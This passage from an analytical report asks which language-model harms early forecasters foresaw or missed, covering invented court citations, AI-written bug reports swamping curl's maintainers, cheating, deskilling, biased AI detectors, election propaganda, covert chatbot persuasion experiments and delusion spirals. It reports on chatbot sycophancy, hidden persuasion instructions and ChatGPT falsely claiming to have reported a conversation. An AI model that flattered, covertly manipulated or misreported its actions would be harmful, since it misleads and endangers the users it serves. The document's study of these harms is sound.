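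But Cyphert feared other errors, namely racist or sexist language, a tendency to repeat old arguments, and "silly mistakes", which she compared to an autocorrect error that turned the Latin phrase *sua sponte* into "sea sponge" in an appeal brief. She cited Marcus and Davis's article on GPT-3 for OpenAI's refusal to give them access, rather than for their warning that nobody could trust the model's output. She foresaw the conduct and the punishment but expected milder errors, so it seems fair to classify this harm as "listed".

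### Checking takes longer than writing

A small team maintains curl, a program that transfers data over the internet and has billions of installations. Until early 2026, the team paid people who reported real security flaws. Language models made it easy to send false reports that looked real. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, examines one that described a nonexistent function and a debugging session and crash that never happened.

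A made-up example shows why such reports multiplied. Suppose a report has a 1% chance of earning $500, so it is worth $5 to the sender on average. The sender will not spend a day writing it for that, but may well spend two minutes asking a chatbot for it. If a maintainer needs two hours to check each report, maintainers spend 200 hours for every report that earns the $500. The sender need not be malicious, or even know that the report is false.

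Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the payments on 1 February 2026. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that false AI reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. Better models presumably explain much of the change, since he found the new reports generally accurate, though much too wordy.

The workload nevertheless increased. In April, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that submissions were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that 15 to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. Plausible reports take longer to assess than absurd ones, often hours or days. In May, Stenberg said he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time (quoted in Willison, 2026).

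In October, the curl project received about ten reports a day for a while. The team decided to handle all but the most serious ones in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg (2026) called this change part of a "survival strategy" in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. The team also limited each contributor to two open code proposals at a time, because many people were submitting long AI-written explanations of changes that Stenberg suspected they did not understand. The number of reports then fell, at least briefly. In one week in November, the team received eight reports and confirmed none of them as vulnerabilities.

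Not all of this is harm, because many of the flaws are real and fixing them makes users safer. Anthropic scanned curl and sent 45 findings. By mid-November, Stenberg had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs. More than 200 people contributed code in 2026, a record for the project, and many had help from AI. The harm is that finding problems has become much cheaper while the number of people who must judge them has barely grown. In an example Stenberg quotes from Contrast Security, an AI scan cost $315, and checking its 3,560 findings would have cost $128,000. The company sells security software, so it has an interest in the comparison, but it is plausible that checking costs more than scanning.

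Office workers do something similar to each other. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,150 American desk workers. About 40% said that in the past month they had received AI-generated work that looked polished but lacked substance, and they estimated that each incident took nearly two hours to deal with. These are recipients' guesses about colleagues' work, and one of the organizations behind the survey sells workplace coaching. Clients can receive such work too. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) describes a report by the consulting firm KPMG that contained AI hallucinations.

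Chatbots can create extra work for both reviewers and authors in peer review. A reviewer may have to hunt for references that an author's chatbot invented. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) discusses this problem. Authors may also have to answer objections that a reviewer's chatbot wrote, as a detection program attributed about a fifth of one major conference's reviews to AI.

OpenAI listed spam as a danger when it announced GPT-2 in 2019. The warning identified easily produced text as a cause, but a reader at the time would have thought of junk mail from scammers, which a filter can often delete. The warning's grade is therefore "mechanism only".

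Software maintainers had better evidence, although it did not involve language models. In October 2020, DigitalOcean offered a free T-shirt to people who proposed four changes to open-source projects. Maintainers received a flood of trivial edits, and their complaints soon led the company to limit the offer to projects that had opted in. A cash reward and a free text generator were likely to cause a worse problem than the T-shirt had.

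### Good homework and bad exams

Weidinger and colleagues mentioned cheating in exams in one sentence, under fraud, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 included "fraudulent academic essay writing" in a list of possible misuses, so both count as "listed". Nassim Dehouche, a university teacher, wrote a whole article on the subject in 2021, *Plagiarism in the age of massive Generative Pre-trained Transformers (GPT-3)*. It counts as "prioritized", although it is more about plagiarism than exams.

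Cheating is hard to measure because students use the same tool for honest and dishonest purposes. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) found that 88% of about 1,000 British undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Only 18% said they had put AI-generated text directly into their work, though some who did so may not have admitted it.

The effect on learning is easier to test. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During math practice, some students had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some had a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

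| Group | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did not notice that they had learned less. The hints prevented most of the damage but did not improve exam results, despite much better practice scores. The experiment covered only a few lessons at one school, so it does not show what happens over years or whether students learn to use the tool better.

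Adults learning a new skill can have the same problem. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But people chose how to use it, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The sample was also small, and the quiz came right after the task.

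There is weaker evidence that people lose skills they already have. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centers that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Doctors were not assigned to the software at random, so changes in the patients or workload could explain the drop. The software was also an image detector rather than a language model, so the result shows only that habitual help may erode a professional's skill.

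Lawyers may soon provide a better test. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (mostly law students working at firms) said they used AI at work. Some law schools now bar it for most coursework. A student who never learns to research cases will also be worse at noticing when AI has invented one.

The early passages on cheating describe a student who deceives an examiner. They do not mention what the student fails to learn, so their grade for loss of skill is "absent". Engineers had worried about people losing skills for decades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators lose the skill of running a plant by hand when a machine normally runs it, yet the designers rely on them to take over when the machine fails.

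### Accusing the wrong student

Many schools responded to cheating with detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. Early detectors often measured how predictable the words were, because language models tend to choose likely ones. But people writing in a second language also tend to choose common words and simple sentence structures.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American eighth graders. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so using AI could have helped the writers avoid suspicion.

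Later results are better. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), at the company that runs the TOEFL and the GRE, a graduate admissions test, trained detectors on a large collection of GRE essays and found no bias against non-native speakers. A school can't count on the same result, because those detectors were tested on the same kind of essay they were trained on. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial detector they tested almost never flagged longer passages written by people, while an older free one often did. It seems wrong to say that detectors in general are biased or useless, but a student's risk of being wrongly flagged can depend on which one the school uses.

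Even a good AI detector can get many innocent students accused. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 student essays, and a detector catches 90 of those but also flags 2% of the 900 that students wrote themselves. Of the 108 students flagged, 18, or one in six, did nothing wrong. If AI had written only 20 of the essays, the same detector would catch 18 and wrongly flag about 20, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

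Courts have an easier task than teachers because a judge can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. The filing is then defective whoever wrote it, and Charlotin includes decisions in which a court only implied that AI had produced the material. A teacher with a detector's score has nothing comparable to look up, and an honest student may have no way to prove who wrote the essay.

OpenAI came close to predicting this problem in November 2019, when it released the full version of GPT-2 with a detector that recognized about 95% of the model's output. The company warned that the detector was not accurate enough to use without human judgment and other evidence. It was concerned about misuse such as disinformation and did not mention students, so the grade is "mechanism only". In January 2023 OpenAI released another detector, which wrongly flagged 9% of human texts in its tests, and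 withdrew it about six months later for low accuracy.

### Who pays for the time saved?

| Harm | Closest early text by AI researchers | Grade | Closest early warning from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations in court | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Mechanism only | Cyphert, 2021: listed |
| Burden of checking AI text | OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, 2019 | Mechanism only | Maintainers' complaints, 2020 (not about language models) |
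| Cheating | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Listed | Dehouche, 2021: prioritized |
| Loss of skill | The same texts on cheating | Absent | Bainbridge, 1983 (not about language models) |
| False accusations | OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, 2019 | Mechanism only | None identified |

Loss of skill is the only one of these harms that never appears in the AI researchers' texts. False accusations against people writing in a second language are almost missing too, because OpenAI warned only about a detector's accuracy in general. Cheating was on the lists but got very little space. The most useful warnings about court filings and plagiarism came from people who taught law or graded essays. The maintainers had already dealt with a flood of worthless contributions.

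Most of these harms begin with an ordinary person trying to save time, and they fall mainly on someone else. A lawyer who skips the research cites cases that don't exist, and opposing counsel spends an afternoon looking for them. A teacher trusts an AI detector instead of talking to a student, and the student has to prove they didn't use a language model. Loss of skill is a partial exception because it may later harm the person who saved the time, but it can also harm a doctor's patients or a lawyer's clients.

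That pattern suggests shifting more of the burden onto the person who saves the time. Courts do this by fining lawyers, and curl does it by making contributors with two open proposals finish one before submitting another. Such rules can also hurt people with few alternatives, such as a tenant who can't afford a lawyer and relies on a chatbot to fight an eviction.

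## Which forecast harms came later, smaller or in another form?

Forecasters mostly missed the harms described so far, or mentioned them in passing. They wrote far more about machine-written political disinformation. OpenAI cited the risk of misleading news articles when it withheld GPT-2, researchers worried about propaganda at a meeting on GPT-3, and in 2023 the skeptic Gary Marcus still ranked misinformation above deaths linked to chatbots. Since then, researchers have found plenty of AI-generated propaganda but little sign that it has changed the result of an election.

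### The slow release of GPT-2

OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019, larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained that the delay gave researchers time to study the risks, and hoped the public would learn to "mistrust everything they read a little more".

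Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate campaigns. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they understood little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage of OpenAI's announcement had prompted the discussion. They found no direct misuse on public forums, but they could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, and they knew several governments had experimented with language models.

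Withholding GPT-2 probably doesn't explain why there was little sign of misuse. Students had already reproduced it, and one group published a similar model that a determined propagandist could have used instead. The quality of the writing was not the main obstacle either. In a Cornell University study, readers found hand-picked news stories by the larger versions of GPT-2 about as credible as real *New York Times* articles.

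### From extremist text to a divided internet

GPT-3 made propaganda easier to produce. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, reported that they had needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training to make GPT-2 write like a mass shooter, but only a few examples to do the same with GPT-3. They also tested GPT-3 with the question of whether QAnon, the anonymous source of an American conspiracy theory, was really a military intelligence official. The model's first answer was that there was no evidence for this. The answer changed to yes when they put three conspiratorial questions and answers before the question. They concluded that without safeguards, extremists would probably use such models successfully and with little effort.

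*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported a broader test of GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. The model was best at writing many short messages on one theme. In a survey, people read five short messages against sanctions on China that GPT-3 had written and humans had selected. The share who opposed sanctions doubled.

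The CSET researchers called a future full of automated deception plausible but not inevitable, and said it was hard to know whether governments would choose this method. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes them as saying that no existing system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian group that interfered in the 2016 American election.

Three months later, Kokotajlo wrote a bolder scenario in which AI propaganda grew enormously from 2024 to 2026, along with AI censorship and partisan systems that kept people inside ideological bubbles. By 2026, Western liberals and conservatives would be using separate sets of technology.

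These forecasts have to be judged separately. The CSET researchers mainly described what language models could do, and later experiments have confirmed that the models can persuade. McGuffie and Newhouse warned of what would happen without safeguards, and because companies did add some, that warning is hard to judge. Kokotajlo described an outcome and gave dates, so events could prove him wrong.

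### Two election years

Around the 2024 election, sixteen American states passed laws on AI in campaigns, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. After the election, Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) found little clear evidence that AI had affected the presidential race, though some experts cautioned that the full story was still unknown. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* reports that Britain's Alan Turing Institute studied that year's European elections and found almost no evidence that AI had affected them.

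The evidence was thin, however. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* compared several collections of AI-generated political content a few months before the presidential election. Four had fewer than 100 examples each, and a broader one at Purdue University, going back to 2017, had just under 500. Collections this small could easily miss a covert campaign.

Some of the most visible uses in 2024 were done openly. NPR (2024) described a video in which the Indonesian party Golkar recreated Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, to endorse its candidates.

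Open use of AI in political ads grew sharply in the 2026 American midterms. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Republican groups accounted for about 80% of the content, according to Amos's *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (2026).

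The Republicans then suffered heavy losses. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, names James Talarico as one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes (realistic fabricated images or recordings). He won his Senate race in Texas. These results don't prove that the ads had no effect, because the Republicans might have done even worse without them. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still counted AI's effectiveness among the open questions two weeks after the vote.

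Something closer to OpenAI's original fear happened more than seven years later. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets, and some legitimate outlets published them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

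The damage may also have taken another form. The law professor Nate Persily told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that the main harm is that dishonest people can dismiss a real recording as fake, rather than that AI fools people. If he is right, studies that look only for changed votes will miss most of the harm. OpenAI's hope in 2019 that people would learn to mistrust what they read also looks less reassuring, because people who distrust everything are easier to convince that a real scandal is fake.

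### "Basically missed this"

Kokotajlo told Collier in 2026 that he had "basically missed this". He said AI propaganda existed, but less than he had feared. He had expected technology companies to keep using moderation to favor the left, and conservatives to respond by building their own internet. Instead, some companies became more neutral or supported Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter, where many people on the left remained.

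He was less sure about the effect on opinion, and said he had "huge error bars". The effect could be negligible, or it could be as large as he had predicted and go unnoticed, because the people with the best data run the bot farms and do not publish. He admitted that he reads comments on Reddit and Twitter to learn what ordinary people think, although bots could easily mislead him.

This is a good reason to be uncertain about how much covert accounts influence opinion. Another is that foreign operations were probably harder to notice before the midterms because the federal government was cooperating less with states and companies, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*. But the forecast that liberals and conservatives would use separate internets was wrong, which anyone can see without secret data.

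### How persuasive is AI?

Language models can be very persuasive, so a lack of ability does not explain their small effects on elections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI models and humans try to change people's opinions on British policy questions in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers increased it by about 7 pence.

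The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. The chatbot had web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally. The others used an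 ordinary version, and some of this second group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

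The margin of error on the one-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so there may have been no change. The attitude score, which combines three questions, did show a small, detectable shift.

### Why a strong ability can have a small effect

A message has to reach people before it can persuade them, so the average effect is

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share of people reached} \times \text{effect on each person reached}$$

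Velez and colleagues estimated that the hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points and moved those people by 0.068 standard deviations. Together, these give an average effect of about 0.034. If the covert arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, which had an effect of 0.36, the average would have been about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). Limited reach therefore cut the effect by about half, and the weakness of the covert arguments cut it to about a fifth of what remained.

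Reach was limited, even though the researchers tried to increase it. They chose basic income because it relates to everyday concerns such as jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version. By the end, 40% still had not encountered it. Politics is also rare in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting.

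The covert arguments were weak partly because they were brief asides in conversations about something else. Some of their effect may also have faded before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time they contacted people again, typically ten months later.

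A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users might leave. Even these restrained arguments made people rate the chatbot as more biased and say they were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment may understate what a determined company could do, because the researchers instructed the chatbot but did not train it to persuade. It may also overstate the danger, because they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions. An effect of this size could still matter in a very close election. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) makes a similar general argument that most people will continue to see little political news, and that AI will matter more by making propaganda cheaper for groups that previously lacked the means to produce it.

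These limits offer little protection in a delusion spiral, because the user chooses the subject and keeps returning to it. A model that barely influences an indifferent voter can strongly influence someone who wants to hear more. Allan Brooks discussed his formula with ChatGPT for about 300 hours, while people in the covert group encountered basic income in two or three conversations on average.

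### Did hostile actors crowd out willing users?

Researchers who studied propagandists may have had less time to study people who liked talking to a chatbot. The best evidence would be records of a choice, such as a funder rejecting a study of users' well-being in favor of one on disinformation, or a team dropping its work on well-being when money arrived for disinformation. Counting the pages written on each subject is a weaker test, because the work on propaganda might not have replaced any work on users.

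In their GPT-2 report, Solaiman and colleagues devoted about 13 of the 16 pages in the chapter on social impacts to malicious actors and the detection of machine-written text. They listed chatbots among the beneficial uses, under entertainment. OpenAI also recruited four outside partners to study disinformation, extremism, detection and bias, but none to study how the model affects people who enjoy using it.

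This explanation fits other texts less well. DeepMind's list of 21 risks had only one more entry for malicious uses than for human-computer interaction. Kokotajlo wrote about both propaganda and chatbots as friends. McGuffie and Newhouse worked at a center on terrorism, so they probably would not have studied loneliness even if they had worried less about extremists.

Attention to hostile actors more clearly affected how researchers interpreted their findings. McGuffie and Newhouse showed that prompting GPT-3 with a few conspiratorial lines could make it confirm a conspiracy theory. A believer could supply those lines just by talking about his beliefs, and get answers that agreed with him. They had found part of the mechanism of a delusion spiral, so their paper is rated "mechanism only" for that harm. But they saw the danger as extremists using the text to recruit other people.

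OpenAI's launch tests in 2025 also focused on malicious people, and they missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. Worry about propaganda may have crowded out attention to sycophancy, but OpenAI might have neglected it anyway.

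## What did the three groups overlook in common?

The skeptics' early texts are not about propaganda, yet skeptics predicted these harms no better than worriers did, so worry about propaganda can't fully explain what the groups missed. A cause common to all three groups would have to be a habit of thought that appears in texts with very different concerns.

Six habits could plausibly explain why all three groups missed these harms. In the table, a habit fits a harm well if most of the early texts show the habit and it would have hidden the harm. The last column names an early text that shows the habit least or not at all.

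| Habit | Delusion spirals | Emotional dependence | Homogenized writing | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging one output at a time | Well | Partly | Well | Weidinger and colleagues |
| Looking for an attacker, a mistreated group or a malfunction | Partly | Well | Well | Dinan and colleagues |
| Treating belief in a humanlike machine as a mistake about its abilities | Partly | Well | Poorly | Dinan and colleagues |
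| Picturing institutions as the main users | Partly | Partly | Partly | Kokotajlo's scenario |
| Neglecting psychiatry, media psychology and studies of companion chatbots | Well | Well | Poorly | Bender and colleagues, in part |
| Giving no rates, dates or numbers of users | Poorly | Partly | Poorly | *Risks from AI persuasion* |

These are rough judgments. With six explanations and only three harms, some would seem to fit by luck.

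### One reply at a time

Weidinger and colleagues illustrated risks with short invented exchanges, usually one question and one answer. They gave no such examples for environmental and economic risks, explaining that the format doesn't convey those risks well. It doesn't convey delusion spirals well either, because they build up over long conversations. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to a million words, and many of the compliments in it would look harmless on their own.

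Dinan and colleagues paid more attention to context, as their yea-sayer effect shows, but only to interpret a single reply. They also distinguished short-term harm, such as a user feeling insulted, from long-term harm, such as society's stereotypes growing stronger. Neither example covers a belief that grows in one person over three weeks.

Judging outputs one at a time also makes homogenized writing hard to notice, because nothing is wrong with any one email. Weidinger and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they noticed that some stereotypes show up only across many stories.

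It explains emotional dependence less well. Most forecasters who listed that harm were already thinking about prolonged use. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, imagined people spending most of their time with bots. Still, the habit continued after the release of ChatGPT. Shi and colleagues complain that researchers have debated whether emotional support from AI helps people but have largely overlooked how it changes whom people turn to next time.

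### The user who got what he asked for

The three groups all looked for an attacker, a mistreated group or a malfunction, which is probably the most important habit they shared. Ethics researchers looked for all of these, skeptics mainly for malfunctions, and AI-risk researchers for a system pursuing a goal its designers had not intended, which is also a kind of malfunction.

The victims Bender and colleagues describe include people stereotyped in text, people recruited or attacked by extremists, and people whose personal details a model reveals. Their closest example of a satisfied customer is someone using a service that writes term papers automatically, which they discuss under "bad actors".

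This explanation was drawn from the three main harms, so they aren't a fair test of it. Other everyday harms are a somewhat better test. AI researchers listed cheating, in which a student deceives an examiner. Loss of skill is absent from the same texts, and it can happen without anyone being deceived, as when a student gets correct homework from a chatbot and learns less. Propaganda, which has an obvious attacker, got more attention than either. Invented court citations are a counterexample, because they are a plain malfunction but still rate no higher than "mechanism only". These are only a handful of cases, but most of them fit the explanation.

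The explanation only partly fits delusion spirals, because the chatbots did malfunction. A researcher looking only for false statements could have found ChatGPT's claim that it had reported its conversation with Allan Brooks, but would probably have missed the flattery that led up to it.

Dinan and colleagues provide the best evidence against this explanation. Besides imagining a companion that tells people what they want to hear, they described the general problem that designers may have to choose between letting people do something they will regret and protecting them from temptation. They cited research on people's preference for immediate rewards. Christiano also saw the problem when he contrasted reported satisfaction with living well. So some forecasters understood that a happy user can be harmed. But Dinan and colleagues used the idea to illustrate a conflict of values, and Christiano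 used it to explain how humanity might lose control of its future.

### A mistake or a relationship?

Forecasters mostly asked what people get wrong about a machine when they treat it as human, rather than what they start to feel for it. Weidinger and colleagues feared that users would misplace their trust in a chatbot, lose privacy, and hold the chatbot responsible for harm instead of its developer. They cited advice from Google researchers to communicate clearly what such a system is and what its limits are. That advice is sensible when users are mistaken about the system, but it may do little for lonely users, since people had grown attached to ELIZA even though they knew it was artificial.

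In one exchange invented by Weidinger and colleagues, a user asks what to cook for dinner, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the user's mood and asks how they are feeling. They used it to show how a chatbot might extract private information. The exchange now looks more significant because it closely resembles the drift that Shi and colleagues describe, in which users go from asking for help with tasks to confiding in the chatbot.

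Bender and colleagues called work on imitating human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development" and asked for research on its harms. Their warning was serious but vague. They wanted to prevent harm to "society and different social groups", but in that passage they did not mention what might happen to the individual who talks to the machine.

Dinan and colleagues could imagine a person having a relationship with a chatbot. In one of their examples, a parent becomes ill from worrying that a companion chatbot is making a child incapable of friendship, although the data turn out not to support the fear. They used the example to show that an unfounded fear can do real harm. The point is fair, and elsewhere they took the displacement of human company seriously. The same worry therefore appears in their paper both as a possible harm and as an example of misperceived risk.

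None of this explains why forecasters missed homogenized writing. People can accept a keyboard's suggestions without feeling anything for it.

### Institutions as users

Bommasani and colleagues wrote about employers and lenders who would all adapt the same model. Researchers at the GPT-3 meeting talked a lot about propagandists. Weidinger and colleagues did consider chatbots, but the existing ones they mentioned were mainly voice assistants and chatbots for customer service and health care. Most of these did not yet run on language models, and Weidinger and colleagues expected a "step-change" in ability once they did.

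This habit was common among ethics researchers but not in all three groups. Kokotajlo described hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, Cotra imagined a model that gives people financial advice, and Dinan and colleagues wrote only about conversation. Even the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment keeps one person company.

### What they had read

The reference lists of three major early texts allow a rough check on whether forecasters neglected the most relevant fields.

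Weidinger and colleagues list roughly 300 references, and none is a study of a companion chatbot. Replika appears only through a 2018 *Wired* article, which they cited for a remark about stigma by Alison Darcy, the founder of a rival chatbot company. The list includes almost no psychiatry. The closest entries include a study of how phone assistants answer questions about mental health and a study of chatbots in psychotherapeutic conversations. They cited the second for its examples of names that suggest a race. They also cited some media psychology, including research on excessive video watching and on screen time and happiness.

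Their evidence was uneven. An appendix lists eleven references for the risk of social stereotypes and one for the risk that people will treat a chatbot as human.

Bender and colleagues cited 158 works, including Weizenbaum's 1976 book and a 1994 study of how people treat computers as social beings, both to explain why readers find meaning in generated text. They were willing to draw on psychology, but mostly cited research on prejudice, such as how small insults and stereotypes affect the people they target.

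The last of the 158 entries in Bender and colleagues' bibliography is a paper on XiaoIce in which Microsoft's engineers gave one of the best warnings about emotional dependence, that users might become addicted. Bender and colleagues cited it in a footnote that uses XiaoIce as an example of a program that steers a model toward a certain style or topic. They may not have studied the ethics section of a long engineering paper they were citing for one technical point.

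Dinan and colleagues cited research on detecting signs of suicide risk in social media posts. This research can help identify people in danger, but it does not show how a chatbot's replies affect them. Their source for the claim that people are particularly open with chatbots about their mental health was an announcement by the software company Oracle. They cited no study for their description of unhealthy reliance on a companion, so they seem to have reached it by thinking about the product.

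The check supports the claim of neglect for delusion spirals and emotional dependence, but ethics researchers wrote all three texts. It is some evidence about skeptics, because Bender was both a skeptic and an ethics researcher, but it is little evidence about AI-risk researchers. The gap was different for homogenized writing, where the missing literature was research on keyboards.

### Risks without numbers

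The labels "observed" and "anticipated" in the DeepMind list do not show whether a risk might affect a hundred people or a hundred million. Weidinger and colleagues quoted published figures when they existed, including company estimates that 80 to 90% of machine learning computing went to running models rather than training them, and official projections of American jobs in customer service and translation. They gave no comparable figure for attachment to a chatbot.

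Dinan and colleagues recognized that the right precautions depend on whether tens or millions of people will use a chatbot. They added that researchers who publish a model for anyone to download may not be able to predict how many people will use it.

The lack of numbers helps explain why warnings about dependence were easy to ignore, but it can't explain why a harm was missing from forecasts altogether. Kokotajlo gave dates and numbers of users, Rodney Brooks gave dates, and *Risks from AI persuasion* gave probabilities. Of these, only *Risks from AI persuasion* listed delusion spirals, and only in a mild form.

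### Blind spots of their own

Even chatbots like XiaoIce and Replika could flatter users, so a system's ability is a poor predictor of harm from flattery. AI-risk researchers tended to assume that harm grows with ability, which is reasonable if the danger is a machine that outwits its supervisors.

Ethics researchers relied on comparisons between social groups. An audit that compares men with women could give a perfect score to a chatbot that harms both equally.

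Skeptics worried about what language models would do to science. In the most skeptical part of their paper, Bender and colleagues warned of wasted research. About 26% of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, an early language model from Google, and they doubted that this work was bringing machines closer to understanding language. They may have been right, but people can feel understood by a language model without considering whether it understands them.

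### Did graver harms deserve to come first?

The three groups may have noticed these harms but had more important things to write about. Anyone who sees even a small chance that AI will kill everyone has good reason to spend little time on lonely chatbot users. *Risks from AI persuasion* ranked persuasion as a whole well below AI with the wrong goals, and Bender and colleagues openly put environmental harm first.

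Setting priorities explains fairly well why the three groups ranked emotional dependence low, but it poorly explains why they overlooked delusion spirals. People can't rank a harm they haven't thought of, and only one early text lists even a mild version of these spirals.

The DeepMind list also counts against the defense that dependence on chatbots was too minor to include. It includes users' disappointment with a chatbot and voice assistants that are female by default. These may belong on the list, but they are not obviously more serious than losing interest in other people. The list was long, so another sentence would have fit. Nobody had estimated how many people would become dependent, so nobody could have shown that the harm was minor.

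### Had the product changed too much?

Weidinger and colleagues finished their work more than a year before ChatGPT, and they had excluded particular applications, which would include a free assistant that anyone can talk to about anything. They also pointed out that few researchers who study how people use computers could get access to powerful chatbots. This made it hard to run the experiments that might have revealed these harms.

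This is a good explanation for the scale of the harm and for how people who start by using a model for tasks gradually come to confide in it. It explains the harms themselves less well, because early forms of all three had appeared by the end of 2021 among people who used XiaoIce, Replika or predictive keyboards.

Kokotajlo's scenario is the hardest case for this defense to explain. He foresaw a product much like the real one, but still treated a bot that drags out conversations as a defect for engineers to fix. Knowing the product in advance would have helped the others, but it evidently wasn't enough for Kokotajlo.

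### How much surprise was unavoidable?

Some of the forecasters expected to miss some harms. Weidinger and colleagues had said so about their list, and Dinan and colleagues thought the effects of a research model might take years or even decades to appear.

Hindsight also makes delusion spirals look easier to predict than they were. Someone who knows the outcome can find misplaced trust, false information and a troubled user in earlier publications, but readers in 2021 had no obvious reason to combine those three. A list of 21 risks contains 1,330 possible groups of three, most of which have probably never harmed anyone.

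People kept overlooking how ChatGPT was being used even after its release. According to Shi and colleagues, much of the early attention to emotional support from AI went to companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, while people were starting to confide in ChatGPT. Researchers could overlook this while it was happening, so it seems harsh to blame anyone for not predicting it in 2021.

The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard's 2023 prediction is the main reason not to excuse everyone on these grounds. But he could try ChatGPT first, so his prediction doesn't show that a psychiatrist would have made it two years earlier. Surprise is a fair excuse for missing delusion spirals, and a weaker one for missing homogenized writing, since Arnold and colleagues had measured a mild form of it. It hardly excuses neglecting emotional dependence, which Microsoft's engineers had already described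 in a paper that Bender and colleagues cited.

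## Which forecasting practices would have caught these harms?

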